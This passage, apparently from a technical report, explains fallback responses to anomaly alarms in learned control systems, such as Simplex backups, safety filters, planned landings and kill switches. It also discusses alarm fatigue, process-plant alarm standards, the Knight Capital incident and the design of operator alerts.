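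In hospitals, the lack of shared data is a bigger obstacle to testing monitors than the lack of a definition of normal behaviour. A hospital often knows the exact day it changed a test or protocol, so researchers could measure a monitor's delay from that date. But most of the studies use private hospital records, and *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) notes a shortage of public datasets and standard benchmarks, which makes monitors hard to compare.

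In one case from routine use, a monitor took roughly three months to detect a change. Clalit Health Services, a large Israeli health organisation, uses a prediction model, not a reinforcement learning agent, to identify chronic patients who are likely to need hospital care, so that nurses can contact them first. According to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), Clalit switched to a new kit for measuring lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme in the blood, in March 2023, and the system that monitors the model's inputs detected the shift in mid-2023. Clalit had made the switch centrally, so the laboratory could have told the people running the model on the first day.

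## What should the system do immediately after an alarm?

An alarm indicates that something unfamiliar has happened, but seldom what it is or how dangerous. The system has to respond before anyone has worked this out, so its designer has to choose the fallback in advance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) makes this choice part of the update strategy that developers prepare for deployment. The strategy covers the immediate response to an alert, how to assess its impact, and how to correct the cause.

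The main difficulty is that the change may have weakened the fallback too, as the heavier load did with the warehouse robot's braking.

### Why stopping can cause harm

A wheeled robot on a level warehouse floor can usually stop and stay where it is. A walking robot balances by constantly adjusting its joints, so if its motors lose power mid-stride, it falls, possibly onto someone. A robotaxi that stops in a junction can block an ambulance, and the problem grows when many cars stop together, as happened during the San Francisco blackout.

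Stopping an agent after an alarm can itself cause harm. A trading agent that stops sending orders still holds whatever it has bought. Suppose it has bought $10 million of shares and was about to sell $10 million of index futures to protect against a fall in the market. If an alarm stops it between the two trades and the market falls 2%, the firm loses about $200,000 that the futures would have offset. In a hospital, stopping an infusion that supports a patient's blood pressure can be dangerous within minutes.

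| System | Risk if it simply stops | Safer state | What that state relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | Falls over | Crouching or sitting | Joint motors, sense of balance, firm ground |
| Robotaxi | Blocks traffic, or another car hits it | Parked clear of traffic, with nobody under or beside it | Brakes, steering, an accurate map, detection of people close to the car |
| Delivery drone | Drops out of the sky | Landed on a clear spot | Rotors, position estimate, battery |
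| Trading agent | Open positions go on losing money | No waiting orders, and a small or hedged position | Link to the exchange, correct records, someone to trade with |
| Dosing aid | Patient goes without treatment | A dose that a clinician set in advance | The pump, an up-to-date protocol, staff who know the aid has stopped |

Most fallback states are safe only for a while. A drone can hover while it waits for instructions, but only until its battery runs low. Automated insulin pumps, which generally don't use reinforcement learning, commonly return to a preset background rate when automatic control stops. That rate doesn't account for the patient's next meal.

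The right state also depends on the situation. Pulling over is normally a better response to a collision than staying in a traffic lane, but it was the wrong one for the Cruise car with a person underneath it.

### Restricting the agent's actions

The mildest fallback leaves the policy in charge but limits what it can do. A robot slows down, a trading agent can send only small orders, and a software agent loses permission to delete files. These limits cause little disruption, so they suit a sensitive monitor that raises more false alarms. Suppose a robot has one false alarm per hour of work. Halving its speed for ten seconds after each alarm would reduce its output by about 0.1%, while stopping it for ten minutes until a person arrives would reduce it by about a seventh.

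Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, tested a limit that tightens as conditions become riskier. A trained agent drove a simulated car, and a filter called CPSS checked each action before the car carried it out. Each run had a safety budget $B$, from which the filter deducted a cost based on how close the car came to other vehicles. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the most that the next action may cost is

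$$\tau_t = \frac{B - C_t}{T - t}\; g$$

where $C_t$ is the cost so far, $T - t$ the number of steps left, and $g$ a factor of at most 1 that falls when traffic is dense or its density changes quickly. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the first action may cost up to 0.1 in light traffic. If the car has used 6 by the halfway point, the limit falls to 4/50 = 0.08, and heavy traffic with $g$ = 0.5 halves it again. When an action exceeds the limit, the filter substitutes the one with the lowest predicted risk of coming too close to another vehicle.

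Over four driving tasks, each with steady traffic and three degrees of change, the filter reduced the average collision rate from 0.082 to 0.007. The main comparison was with the same agent without the filter, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from adapting the limit. A fixed limit might have done nearly as well. The tests also favoured the filter because they varied traffic density, which it measures directly.

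Tomashevskiy's guarantee that every action stays within the limit assumes that an acceptable action always exists and that the filter correctly judges which actions are acceptable. Both assumptions can fail on ice, where a filter designed for dry roads would still rate late braking as safe. Restricting the agent's actions works only if they still have roughly their usual effect. If a fault has reversed a robot's steering, driving slowly gives people more time to react, but the robot still turns the wrong way.

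### Handing control to a simpler controller

When the policy is no longer reliable even within limits, another controller has to take over. The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify (here the learned policy), a simple backup that engineers can verify, and a decision module that switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

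The system has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent an accident. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines an admissible state as one that satisfies every safety limit. A recoverable state is an admissible state from which the backup can keep the system within those limits from then on. A robot driving at full speed towards a wall one centimetre away is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable because the backup can't stop the robot in time.

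At each step, the learned policy proposes a command and the backup computes its own, so that it is always ready. The decision module then predicts whether the system would still be recoverable after the policy's command. If so, the command goes through. If not, the backup's command replaces it. (When the policy may have control again is a separate problem.)

A common shortcut is to shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the system can move in one step, and to switch as soon as the system leaves the smaller set. For example, the warehouse robot travels at 1.5 metres per second and needs 0.75 metres to brake. It makes ten decisions a second, so it moves 0.15 metres between decisions and has to switch when the nearest obstacle is 0.9 metres away.

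This switch doesn't need a novelty alarm, because it checks where a command would lead, not whether the situation is familiar. It can therefore stop a policy that has begun to behave dangerously even if no monitor has detected a problem. But its prediction depends on a model of the machine. If a heavier load has doubled the braking distance to 1.5 metres, the switch will still activate the backup only when the obstacle is 0.9 metres away, and the machine will hit it even though the backup brakes correctly.

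*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) states that Simplex guarantees safety only if the backup and the decision module work correctly, and that the original design protects the machine only from faults in the complex controller. A heavier load is not a fault in any controller, so the guarantee does not cover it.

A novelty monitor is useful here because, after an alarm, the decision module can change to a more pessimistic model, such as one that assumes half the normal braking force. The switch would then act at 1.65 metres, early enough for the heavier load. The designer still has to decide in advance how much worse the brakes might get.

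The backup also needs information that the change hasn't corrupted. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that ordinary redundancy, such as running several copies of a program, remains vulnerable to faults that the copies share. Different algorithms or kinds of sensor share fewer faults. If the policy and the backup both depend on one smudged camera, they will make the same mistake, but a laser scanner or a contact switch on the bumper may still work.

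Engineers can't always verify a backup in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace the advance proof with checks made while the system is running. In one case study, neural networks that occasionally issued unsafe commands still avoided collisions between F-16 aircraft. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), such designs check whole sequences of commands and return to a stored safe sequence if a check doesn't finish in time. Checking at runtime allows more capable backups, but it takes computing time and still requires a model of how the machine responds.

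### How much time there is

Suppose a change becomes observable at time $t_0$. If the learned policy stays in control, the system leaves the recoverable set at some later time $t_R$. The alarm comes after the detection delay $T_d$, and the backup takes effect after a further switching time $T_s$, which includes computation, communication and the lag of the motors or brakes. The backup can prevent the accident only if it takes over before $t_R$:

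$$t_0 + T_d + T_s < t_R, \qquad\text{or}\qquad T_d + T_s < t_R - t_0$$

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the time budget. For a robot that drives at a constant speed $v$ towards an obstacle at distance $d$ and can slow down at a rate $a$, the last recoverable point is where the remaining distance equals the braking distance, $v^2/2a$. The robot reaches that point after

$$t_R - t_0 = \frac{d - v^2/2a}{v} = \frac{d}{v} - \frac{v}{2a}$$

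For the warehouse robot two metres from a person, the budget is 1.33 − 0.5 = 0.83 seconds. If detection takes 0.5 seconds and switching takes 0.1, the backup takes over with 0.23 seconds to spare. With the heavier load, the budget falls to 0.33 seconds and the backup takes over 0.27 seconds too late. Driving slightly slower from the start, at 1.3 metres per second, would solve the problem by raising the budget with the heavier load to 0.67 seconds.

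Detection delays vary, so it is safer to compare the budget with a delay that the monitor rarely exceeds, such as the 99th percentile in tests, than with the average. Even the average may be too long. The cumulative-sum rule described earlier takes about ten steps to detect a shift of one standard deviation. At ten steps a second, that is about one second, which is more than the robot's whole budget. The designer would then have to reduce the speed, keep the robot further from people, or rely on a switch that doesn't wait for an alarm.

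The same calculation applies to a trading firm, with money in place of distance. Suppose the firm can lose $1 million before its lender intervenes, an agent is losing $20,000 a second, and closing its positions would cost $400,000. The position is recoverable until losses reach $600,000, which takes 30 seconds. A person who needs a minute to find the right switch is too slow, so the first response has to be automatic.

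For an irreversible action, such as injecting a drug, the last recoverable moment is just before the action itself.

### When the backup action is unfamiliar too

A learned backup may be no more reliable after a change than the policy it replaces. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) address this problem in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* with UNISafe, a filter that can override a robot's action or halt the robot.

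The filter relies on a world model, which again represents the situation compactly as $z$. Seo and colleagues use reinforcement learning inside this model to train a backup policy and a safety value $V$, which estimates how close the robot will come to failure even if it acts as safely as it can. A negative value means the robot can no longer avoid failure. $V$ serves the same purpose as the recoverable set in Simplex, but the filter learns it from data.

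World models can make absurd predictions about situations missing from their data. In one example, a model had no data on cars entering a certain forbidden zone. When the imagined car drove into it, the model's next prediction put the car somewhere safe, so a filter based on that model would have allowed the manoeuvre. To prevent this, Seo and colleagues train an ensemble of networks (five for the robot arm) to predict the next description, and treat strong disagreement between them as a failure in its own right. They set the limit on disagreement, $\epsilon$, by conformal prediction from familiar runs. The full rule is

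$$\text{action} = \begin{cases} \text{task policy's action} & \text{if } V(z') > \delta \\ \text{backup action} & \text{if } V(z') \le \delta \text{ and } D(z, \text{backup action}) \le \epsilon \\ \text{halt} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $z'$ is the predicted result of the task policy's action, $D$ the disagreement and $\delta$ a small margin. The robot halts and asks for a person when the task policy's action looks unsafe and the networks also disagree too much about the backup action.

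The main test covered the override but not the halt. A simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Across 1,000 random starting conditions, the policy alone failed in 41% of runs. A filter that did not account for unfamiliarity reduced this to 30%, and UNISafe reduced it to 20%. UNISafe also ran out of time in 8% of runs, compared with 1% for the policy alone. A version of UNISafe that did not separate random noise from lack of knowledge failed in 18% of runs but ran out of time in 28%, so its failure rate was lower partly because it left more runs unfinished.

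Seo and colleagues demonstrated the halt on a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower. The arm kept working when the target block changed colour and halted when the scene looked very different from the training images. These demonstrations don't show how often the arm would halt needlessly or too late.

The halting rule can miss changes because $D$ depends on the current description and the planned action, not on what happens next. If someone swaps a block for a heavier one that looks the same, the networks may all make the same wrong prediction, and the arm will carry on. A monitor that compares predictions with outcomes would complement the filter. Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in familiar conditions and meets no unknown disturbances, and call for a separate monitor of the whole system.

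Halting is also easier for an arm bolted to a table than for most robots. For a walking robot, the last line of the rule would have to be a controlled crouch, which might itself be unfamiliar.

### Preparing a planned stop

A planned stop takes the system to a chosen safe state, such as a landing site or the side of a road. Engineers usually list the options by hand, and the list may not fit the situation. For example, a drone programmed to land on a particular roof shouldn't land there if it is on fire. Large language models can recognise this kind of problem, but they may take seconds to reply.

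*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that divides the work between a small, fast language model and a larger, slower one. The small model converts a description of the scene into a list of numbers and compares it with stored examples from normal flights. If none of the examples is similar, the larger model assesses whether the anomaly is dangerous and, if so, chooses a recovery site.

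While the large model chooses a site, the drone's flight controller plans a path to every available site and requires all of these paths to be identical for the first $K$ steps, the longest time the model may take. The drone can then still reach whichever site the model chooses. In practice, it slows down while it waits.

In 500 simulated scenarios run by Sinha and colleagues, the drone reached the site the model chose every time with AESOP, compared with 23% of the time with a planner that ignored the model's response time and 15% with one that started planning only after the danger became known. These figures don't measure whether the model chose the right site. In a separate test on written scenarios for an air taxi, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones.

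The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for a reply. When Sinha and colleagues timed the models for their experiments with a real drone, GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average to reason through a case, and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1. The simulated drone, at its average speed of 2.5 metres per second, would travel 3.75 metres in 1.5 seconds and 47 metres in 18.9. These were 2024 models, and newer ones may be faster, but the guarantee holds only if the reply arrives within $K$ steps, which can't be assured with a remote model on an unreliable network.

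FORTRESS, a later system described in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), does its slow reasoning before the alarm. During normal flight, a vision-language model picks out possible landing sites and stores their coordinates. Another model lists general kinds of danger, such as "near human" or "high temperature". After an alarm, a fast text-comparison model checks places along the route against this list, and an ordinary path planner plans a path to one of the stored sites.

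A four-legged robot recorded scenes in a room under construction. On these scenes, the best version of the danger check had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on dangerous and on safe scenes) of 0.90, and the best of three language models that judged the scenes directly scored 0.87. But the check's score depended heavily on which text-comparison model it used. The model that scored 0.97 on invented scenes for a boat scored only 0.73 here, and a developer has to choose a model before knowing which hazards the robot will meet. Even the best version missed 18% of the dangerous scenes.

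Both systems rely on the drone responding as expected, because their planners use a fixed model of its motion. They are designed for hazards in the scene, such as a burning roof, rather than faults in the drone, such as a damaged rotor. The choice of fallback should therefore depend on the type of alarm. If the scene looks strange but the drone is moving as predicted, a planned route to another site is reasonable. If the drone isn't responding normally to commands, a long route is risky, and landing immediately may be better.

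### Cutting power or market access

Cutting the power is the strongest fallback for a machine, and it depends the least on software. It works even if the cameras, models and policy are all wrong, as long as the agent can't block the cut-off. But the machine must come to rest safely once the power is off. Many industrial arms have spring-loaded brakes that close when the power fails and hold the arm in place. Without power, a walking robot generally collapses, and a car at speed keeps rolling. For these machines, engineers may prefer a controlled stop, which removes power only once the machine is at rest, though the brakes and controls must then work for a few seconds longer.

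In trading, the equivalent is to cut off the agent's access to the market. The firm has to block new orders first, or the agent may replace orders as fast as the firm cancels them. It then cancels the orders still waiting at the exchange. Some may trade before the cancellation arrives, so the firm has to compare its records with the exchange's to find out what it owns.

A kill switch combines these steps in one control, which a person or an automatic loss limit can trigger. Staff can use it before they find the fault, which would have mattered at Knight Capital. The switch needs a route to the market that doesn't depend on the agent. If an exchange changes its message format and the agent's orders go wrong, cancellations sent through the same software may fail too. A broker or exchange that can cancel the firm's orders directly provides another route.

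The kill switch leaves the firm with its existing positions, and someone has to decide whether to keep, hedge or sell them. Selling everything at once can make losses worse, as it did in August 2007. A small hedge may be a better first step if the firm still trusts its records.

Exchanges can also halt trading for everyone, in one share or across the whole market. A circuit breaker does this automatically when a price moves by a set amount. The pause gives firms time to check their systems and look for news that explains the move, but they can't sell or hedge on that exchange until it ends. A circuit breaker also isn't triggered by trouble that doesn't affect the price it tracks. One tied to a share index, for example, would not have halted trading when the quantitative funds' heavy losses began.

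### Switches for a whole market

In *Agents of change*, a speech given in June, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) asked whether AI trading needs its own version of these controls. She suggested guardrails such as circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She raised this as a question for simulations to explore and did not specify who would operate a switch or what would trigger it. She is concerned that agents responding in the same way to the same event could make price swings worse. US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr gave a similar warning in November, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. He added that even legitimate agents acting for bank customers could speed up bank runs and overwhelm traditional safeguards.

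Few financial firms yet give agents broad freedom. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports on an October survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Among firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions under human control, 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covers AI agents in general, so we can't tell from it how many learned to trade by reinforcement learning.

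Four months before Breeden's speech, members of a forum she co-chairs questioned the use of kill switches. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), some members worried that a switch could disrupt critical functions, for example by impeding payments across the financial system when it shuts off a system. Members also discussed whether agents might act too quickly for kill switches and circuit breakers to work as intended.

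The concern about payments is most serious if one system handles both trading and payments. If firms have separated the two functions beforehand, a switch that blocks new orders but leaves payments running would largely avoid the problem. But even that switch could do damage if AI agents supply many of the standing offers to buy and sell. Removing these agents all at once would leave everyone else with fewer trading partners just when they most want to trade, much as happened when traders who supplied such offers withdrew in August 2007.

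Officials operating a switch by hand may act too late, while an automatic switch may stop a market that is only reacting to bad news. Temporarily limiting the size or rate of AI agents' orders would do less harm in a false alarm than a complete stop, but regulators would need a way to tell which orders come from AI agents. Some Consortium members favoured the narrower measure of having individual firms build predefined circuit breakers into their own systems for certain high-risk uses.

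## How should operators be alerted?

A fallback gives operators time, but they still have to find out what changed and decide what to do. An alarm is a signal inside the system, and an alert is a message that reaches the operator. A designer doesn't have to turn every alarm into an alert, and most monitors raise too many alarms for that to be practical.

### How many alarms are real?

Researchers often report false alarm rates per step, which makes the rates look small. A robot controller that runs 50 times a second takes 180,000 steps an hour. If its monitor has a false alarm rate of 0.01 per step and errors on different steps are independent, it raises about 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds. The thresholds that Mittag and colleagues used, which flagged about 5% of normal steps, would produce about 9,000 an hour at this speed.

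In practice errors come in bursts, so an operator would notice fewer separate alarms than errors. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) counted separate false alarms for a driving aid that listens for hazards the driver can't see. With false positives limited to 1%, 2% and 5% of short stretches of sound, the aid raised 58, 107 and 262 false alarms per hour, respectively. The researchers had only about six minutes of hazard-free recordings, so the lowest figure represents six alarms. Still, a designer can compare an hourly count with the number of alarms a person can handle, which isn't possible with a percentage of steps.

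One simple remedy is to alert operators only after three flagged steps in a row. If errors were independent, this would reduce 1,800 false alarms an hour to about one every five and a half hours, and would delay alerts by an extra 0.04 seconds. The real improvement is much smaller because errors come in bursts.

Suppose the designer does get the rate down to one false alarm every ten hours, which is one in 1.8 million steps. Suppose also that the environment really changes once in 1,000 hours, and that the monitor detects 90% of changes. In 1,000 hours, it then raises 0.9 real alarms on average and 100 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

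$$\frac{dr}{dr+f} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1} \approx 0.009$$

where $d$ is the chance of detecting a change, $r$ the number of real changes per hour and $f$ the number of false alarms per hour. Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. A monitor that caught every change would barely improve on this, at one in 101. For half of the alarms to be real, false alarms would have to become about a hundred times rarer, at one in 1,100 hours.

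People can easily overlook this when a monitor's accuracy sounds high, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a computer security survey, credits Axelsson with formalising the problem for attack detection and says that, two decades later, it is a main cause of alert fatigue.

Adding a second check helps more than improving the monitor's detection rate. Suppose the monitor raises 100 false alarms for every 0.9 real ones. If a short braking test rejects 95% of the false alarms and confirms 90% of the real ones, 5 false alarms and 0.81 real ones remain, so about one alert in seven is real. The test takes time, so it suits a robot that has already slowed down. The test also has to fail for different reasons than the monitor does.

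It can be rational to investigate every alarm even if only one in 100 is real. If each takes five minutes to investigate, 100 false alarms per 1,000 hours of operation add about eight hours of work, which is worthwhile if a missed change could kill someone. But people may not keep investigating properly after dozens of false alarms.

### What false alarms do to people

A single false alarm can slow people down. In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026) put 80 drivers in a simulator with an in-car alert that told them to make way for an emergency vehicle. Each driver received three alerts, each about 18 seconds before the vehicle was due to pass. One alert was false, and no vehicle came. This was the first alert for some drivers and the second for the others.

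At the first true alert, drivers held up the emergency vehicle by an average of 1.58 seconds if they had not yet had a false alert, and 8.45 seconds if they had. By the last alert, when everyone had experienced one of each, the delays were 3.6 and 3.95 seconds, and the order of the alerts no longer made a significant difference.

The drivers didn't know that the car would give such alerts, so their first one shaped their whole idea of the system. Trained operators would know more at the start, but it would still be sensible to introduce a monitor by showing them some real faults that it catches. Otherwise, they will probably see only false alarms in their first weeks with it.

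*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) tested larger numbers of false alarms. In the first experiment, 46 drivers watched short dashcam clips, each containing a hazard, and reported which side of the road the hazard was on. Warning beeps made the drivers up to about 0.4 seconds faster, and helped even when they came a tenth of a second after the hazard appeared.

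In the second experiment, half of the clips contained no hazard, and some of the beeps were false. The beeps didn't help the 48 new drivers, even in a group for whom 80% of the beeps were correct. False alarms may not be the only reason, because hazards were also less common than in the first experiment. The drivers located about 93% of the hazards anyway, which left little room for improvement. Alerts might matter more to an operator who can't see a fault directly. But the rate calculated above, one correct alert in 100, is far below 80%.

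For *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) collected every patient monitor alarm in three Swedish emergency departments over two months. There were 396,011 alarms, and the two busier departments each averaged one every 30 seconds. About 85% of the alarms were technical, caused by problems such as a loose electrode. The monitors apply fixed limits to pulse, oxygen and similar readings, and do not use a learning agent.

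Johansson and colleagues found that staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe alarms and 132 seconds to confirm less severe ones. A quarter of the less severe alarms went unconfirmed for almost 15 minutes or longer. Staff also confirmed these alarms more slowly as alarms became more frequent, by about one second for every five extra alarms per hour, but hardly slowed for the most severe ones. They were evidently ranking the alarms, and the severity levels helped them do it. Busy hours bring more alarms and leave staff less time to answer them, so the alarms may not have caused all of the slowing. The researchers also could not tell how many alarms were false.

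Some people switch alarms off. In one survey cited by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts and positive effects in 14.

### What process plants have learned

Refineries and chemical plants have worked on this problem for decades, partly because of accidents such as the July 1994 explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. A lightning strike had upset the plant. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's safety regulator HSE, describes a barrage of alarms that lasted five hours before the explosion. *Alarm management*, from Human Factors 101, puts the rate at more than one alarm every two to three seconds, close to that of the robot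 monitor above. The two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes. Amid the alarms, operators failed to notice liquid building up in a vessel, which overflowed and led to the explosion.

Many of these alarms were presumably correct, because the plant was in trouble. A low false alarm rate alone would not have protected the operators, so plants also limit the total number of alarms.

The main standards are ISA-18.2, its international counterpart IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects their targets.

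| Measure, for each operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Alarms in the busiest ten minutes | At most 10 | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms still active after about 24 hours | Fewer than 5 or 10, depending on the standard | More than 20 |
| Mix of priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | Too many high |

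An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. An average of one alarm every ten minutes gives the operator time to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond before the next one. In *How to Solve Common Problems with Industrial Alarm Systems*, Dunn and Sands, co-chairs of the ISA-18.2 committee, consider fewer than six alarms an hour very likely acceptable, 12 about the most an operator can manage, and more than 30 very likely too demanding, though they note that not everyone agrees with these numbers.

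The targets are for large plants with a central control room, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust them. They also predate the latest version of the guide, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). They are still useful as a rough check on a fleet of robots. If one person supervises $N$ robots and can handle six alerts an hour, each robot may produce at most $6/N$ alerts an hour. If each robot raises one false alarm every ten hours, 60 robots produce six an hour, which leaves no room for alerts about flat batteries, blocked aisles or real changes.

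Plants reduce the number of alarms mainly by asking what each one is for. Dunn and Sands explain that a signal counts as an alarm only if the operator has to respond to it. Anything operators only need to know about belongs on a separate list. Reviewing alarms this way commonly removes half of a plant's alarms. For a learning agent, a brief rise in the monitor's score that led to a few seconds of slower driving would go on the separate list.

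### Knight Capital's unread warnings

On 1 August 2012, systems at the broker Knight Capital sent correct warnings well before faulty software began to do damage, but nobody had the job of reading them. The software was conventional, not a learning agent. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives a detailed account.

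Knight handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to the exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to detect when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

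In late July 2012, while Knight was installing new code on the router's eight servers to replace Power Peg, a technician missed one server, and no second person checked the work. The new code reused a flag that had once switched Power Peg on. On the missed server, any order with that flag would therefore activate Power Peg, which could no longer detect when to stop.

The first signs came at about 8:01 am, when an internal system began sending emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't look at them when they arrived. Nobody used them to diagnose the fault later that morning.

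After the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders to the exchanges for customer orders that were already complete. Senior staff soon noticed a large position building up in one account, but couldn't quickly work out where it came from because the account collected positions from several sources, including trades the system couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The display staff were watching had no automatic alerts and didn't show the limits, so staff had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate.

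Knight had no procedure for an incident like this. Its technology staff searched for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they took the natural step of undoing the latest change, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This activated Power Peg on those servers as well and made the problem worse.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. This left Knight with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short. It eventually lost more than $460 million. Knight also agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings (SEC, 2013).

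If the positions grew steadily, they increased by about $2.5 million a second, and the account passed its $2 million limit within the first second. An automatic stop at that limit would have prevented nearly all of the loss. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. The SEC also concluded that Knight could have prevented the incident by including the emails in its monitoring, and that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

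Knight had received a different kind of warning ten months earlier, when one of its desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not broadly consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

All of this could happen with a learning agent instead of the router. The diagnosis would probably be harder, because a neural network doesn't produce an error message identifying the defective part.

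### What an alert should contain

Under HSE's principles for plants, an alarm should alert, inform and guide the operator, and each one needs a defined response and enough time to carry it out. Dunn and Sands want operators to know every alarm's probable cause, the action to take, and what will happen if they do nothing.

When the environment changes without warning, the probable cause is the least reliable of these, because nobody anticipated the change. An alert about such a change should therefore begin with what the monitor observed. The table applies this to the warehouse robot with the heavy box and to an alert that Knight's staff might have received just after the market opened.

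| The operator needs to know | Warehouse robot | Knight's router |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Braking is half as strong as predicted | The router is trading far more shares than customers ordered |
| Since when | 10:42, just after loading | 9:30, when the market opened |
| What the system is already doing | Standing still with its brakes on | Still sending orders |
| How long there is to decide | No immediate danger, but two robots are waiting behind it | No time left: the account is over its $2 million limit |
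| Which choices are open | Unload it, move it at walking pace, or leave it there | Disconnect the router now, then look for the fault |

The observation in an alert should be specific enough to act on. An operator who reads "braking is half as strong as predicted" can check the load, the brakes or the floor, but one who reads "anomaly score 7.3" doesn't know where to look. Some monitors can also suggest a cause, as RAPT does for a humanoid robot, but the alert should mark the suggestion as a guess. Knight Capital's staff acted on a plausible guess and made things worse. Disconnecting the router would have worked whatever the cause, and the alert should list options like that first.

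Knowing when a change began helps the operator decide what else to check. If a dosing aid's inputs changed on Monday morning and the alert came on Wednesday, a clinician needs to review two days of recommendations. A cumulative-sum monitor can estimate when the change began.

Alerts should also include what the system has measurably done, not just what it was told to do. A robot that has received a stop command may still be rolling, so "speed zero for five seconds" is better evidence that it has stopped, particularly after a change that might have weakened the brakes.

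An alert should include how long the operator has to decide and what will happen when that time runs out. "Lands by itself in four minutes" is more useful to a drone's operator than "battery 18%", which the operator would have to convert into minutes under pressure. If the system can't estimate the time, the alert should include a note that it is unknown.

Sound gets attention faster than a display. In the study by Weibull and colleagues, drivers who heard the alert delayed the emergency vehicle by an average of 3.37 seconds, compared with 5.41 seconds for those who saw the same words on the dashboard. Like driving, supervising robots on a screen occupies the eyes. But reading everything in the table aloud would be slow, so it is probably better to use a short sound for urgent alerts and show the details on screen.

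### Ranking and grouping alerts

Dunn and Sands recommend ranking alarms by how soon the operator must act and how much harm the operator can still prevent. They warn against the common practice of giving higher priority to readings that are further from normal. Reviews based on their principle have sometimes changed 80% of a plant's alarm priorities, mostly to lower ones.

An alert's priority should depend on the harm the operator can still prevent, rather than on the monitor's score. With a learning agent, it is tempting to use the score because the monitor already produces one, but new lighting can produce a high score and do no harm, while a slightly weaker brake could injure someone. If the robot has already stopped safely, the operator can prevent only a delay, so the alert can have a low priority even if the score is very high.

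This method assumes that the automatic protections work, or that separate alarms reveal when they don't. That assumption is less likely to hold after an unannounced change than in a refinery. If the robot can't confirm that it has stopped, the alert should go straight to the highest priority.

Many alarms can also have a single cause. Plants often have alarms that "chatter", switching on and off repeatedly as a reading hovers around its limit. Dunn and Sands describe a simple fix in which the alarm stays on until the reading has been normal for 60 seconds, so a whole series becomes one alarm. This doesn't delay the first warning, but it doesn't help with a monitor that is wrong too often. With a false alarm every two seconds, the alarm would practically never turn off.

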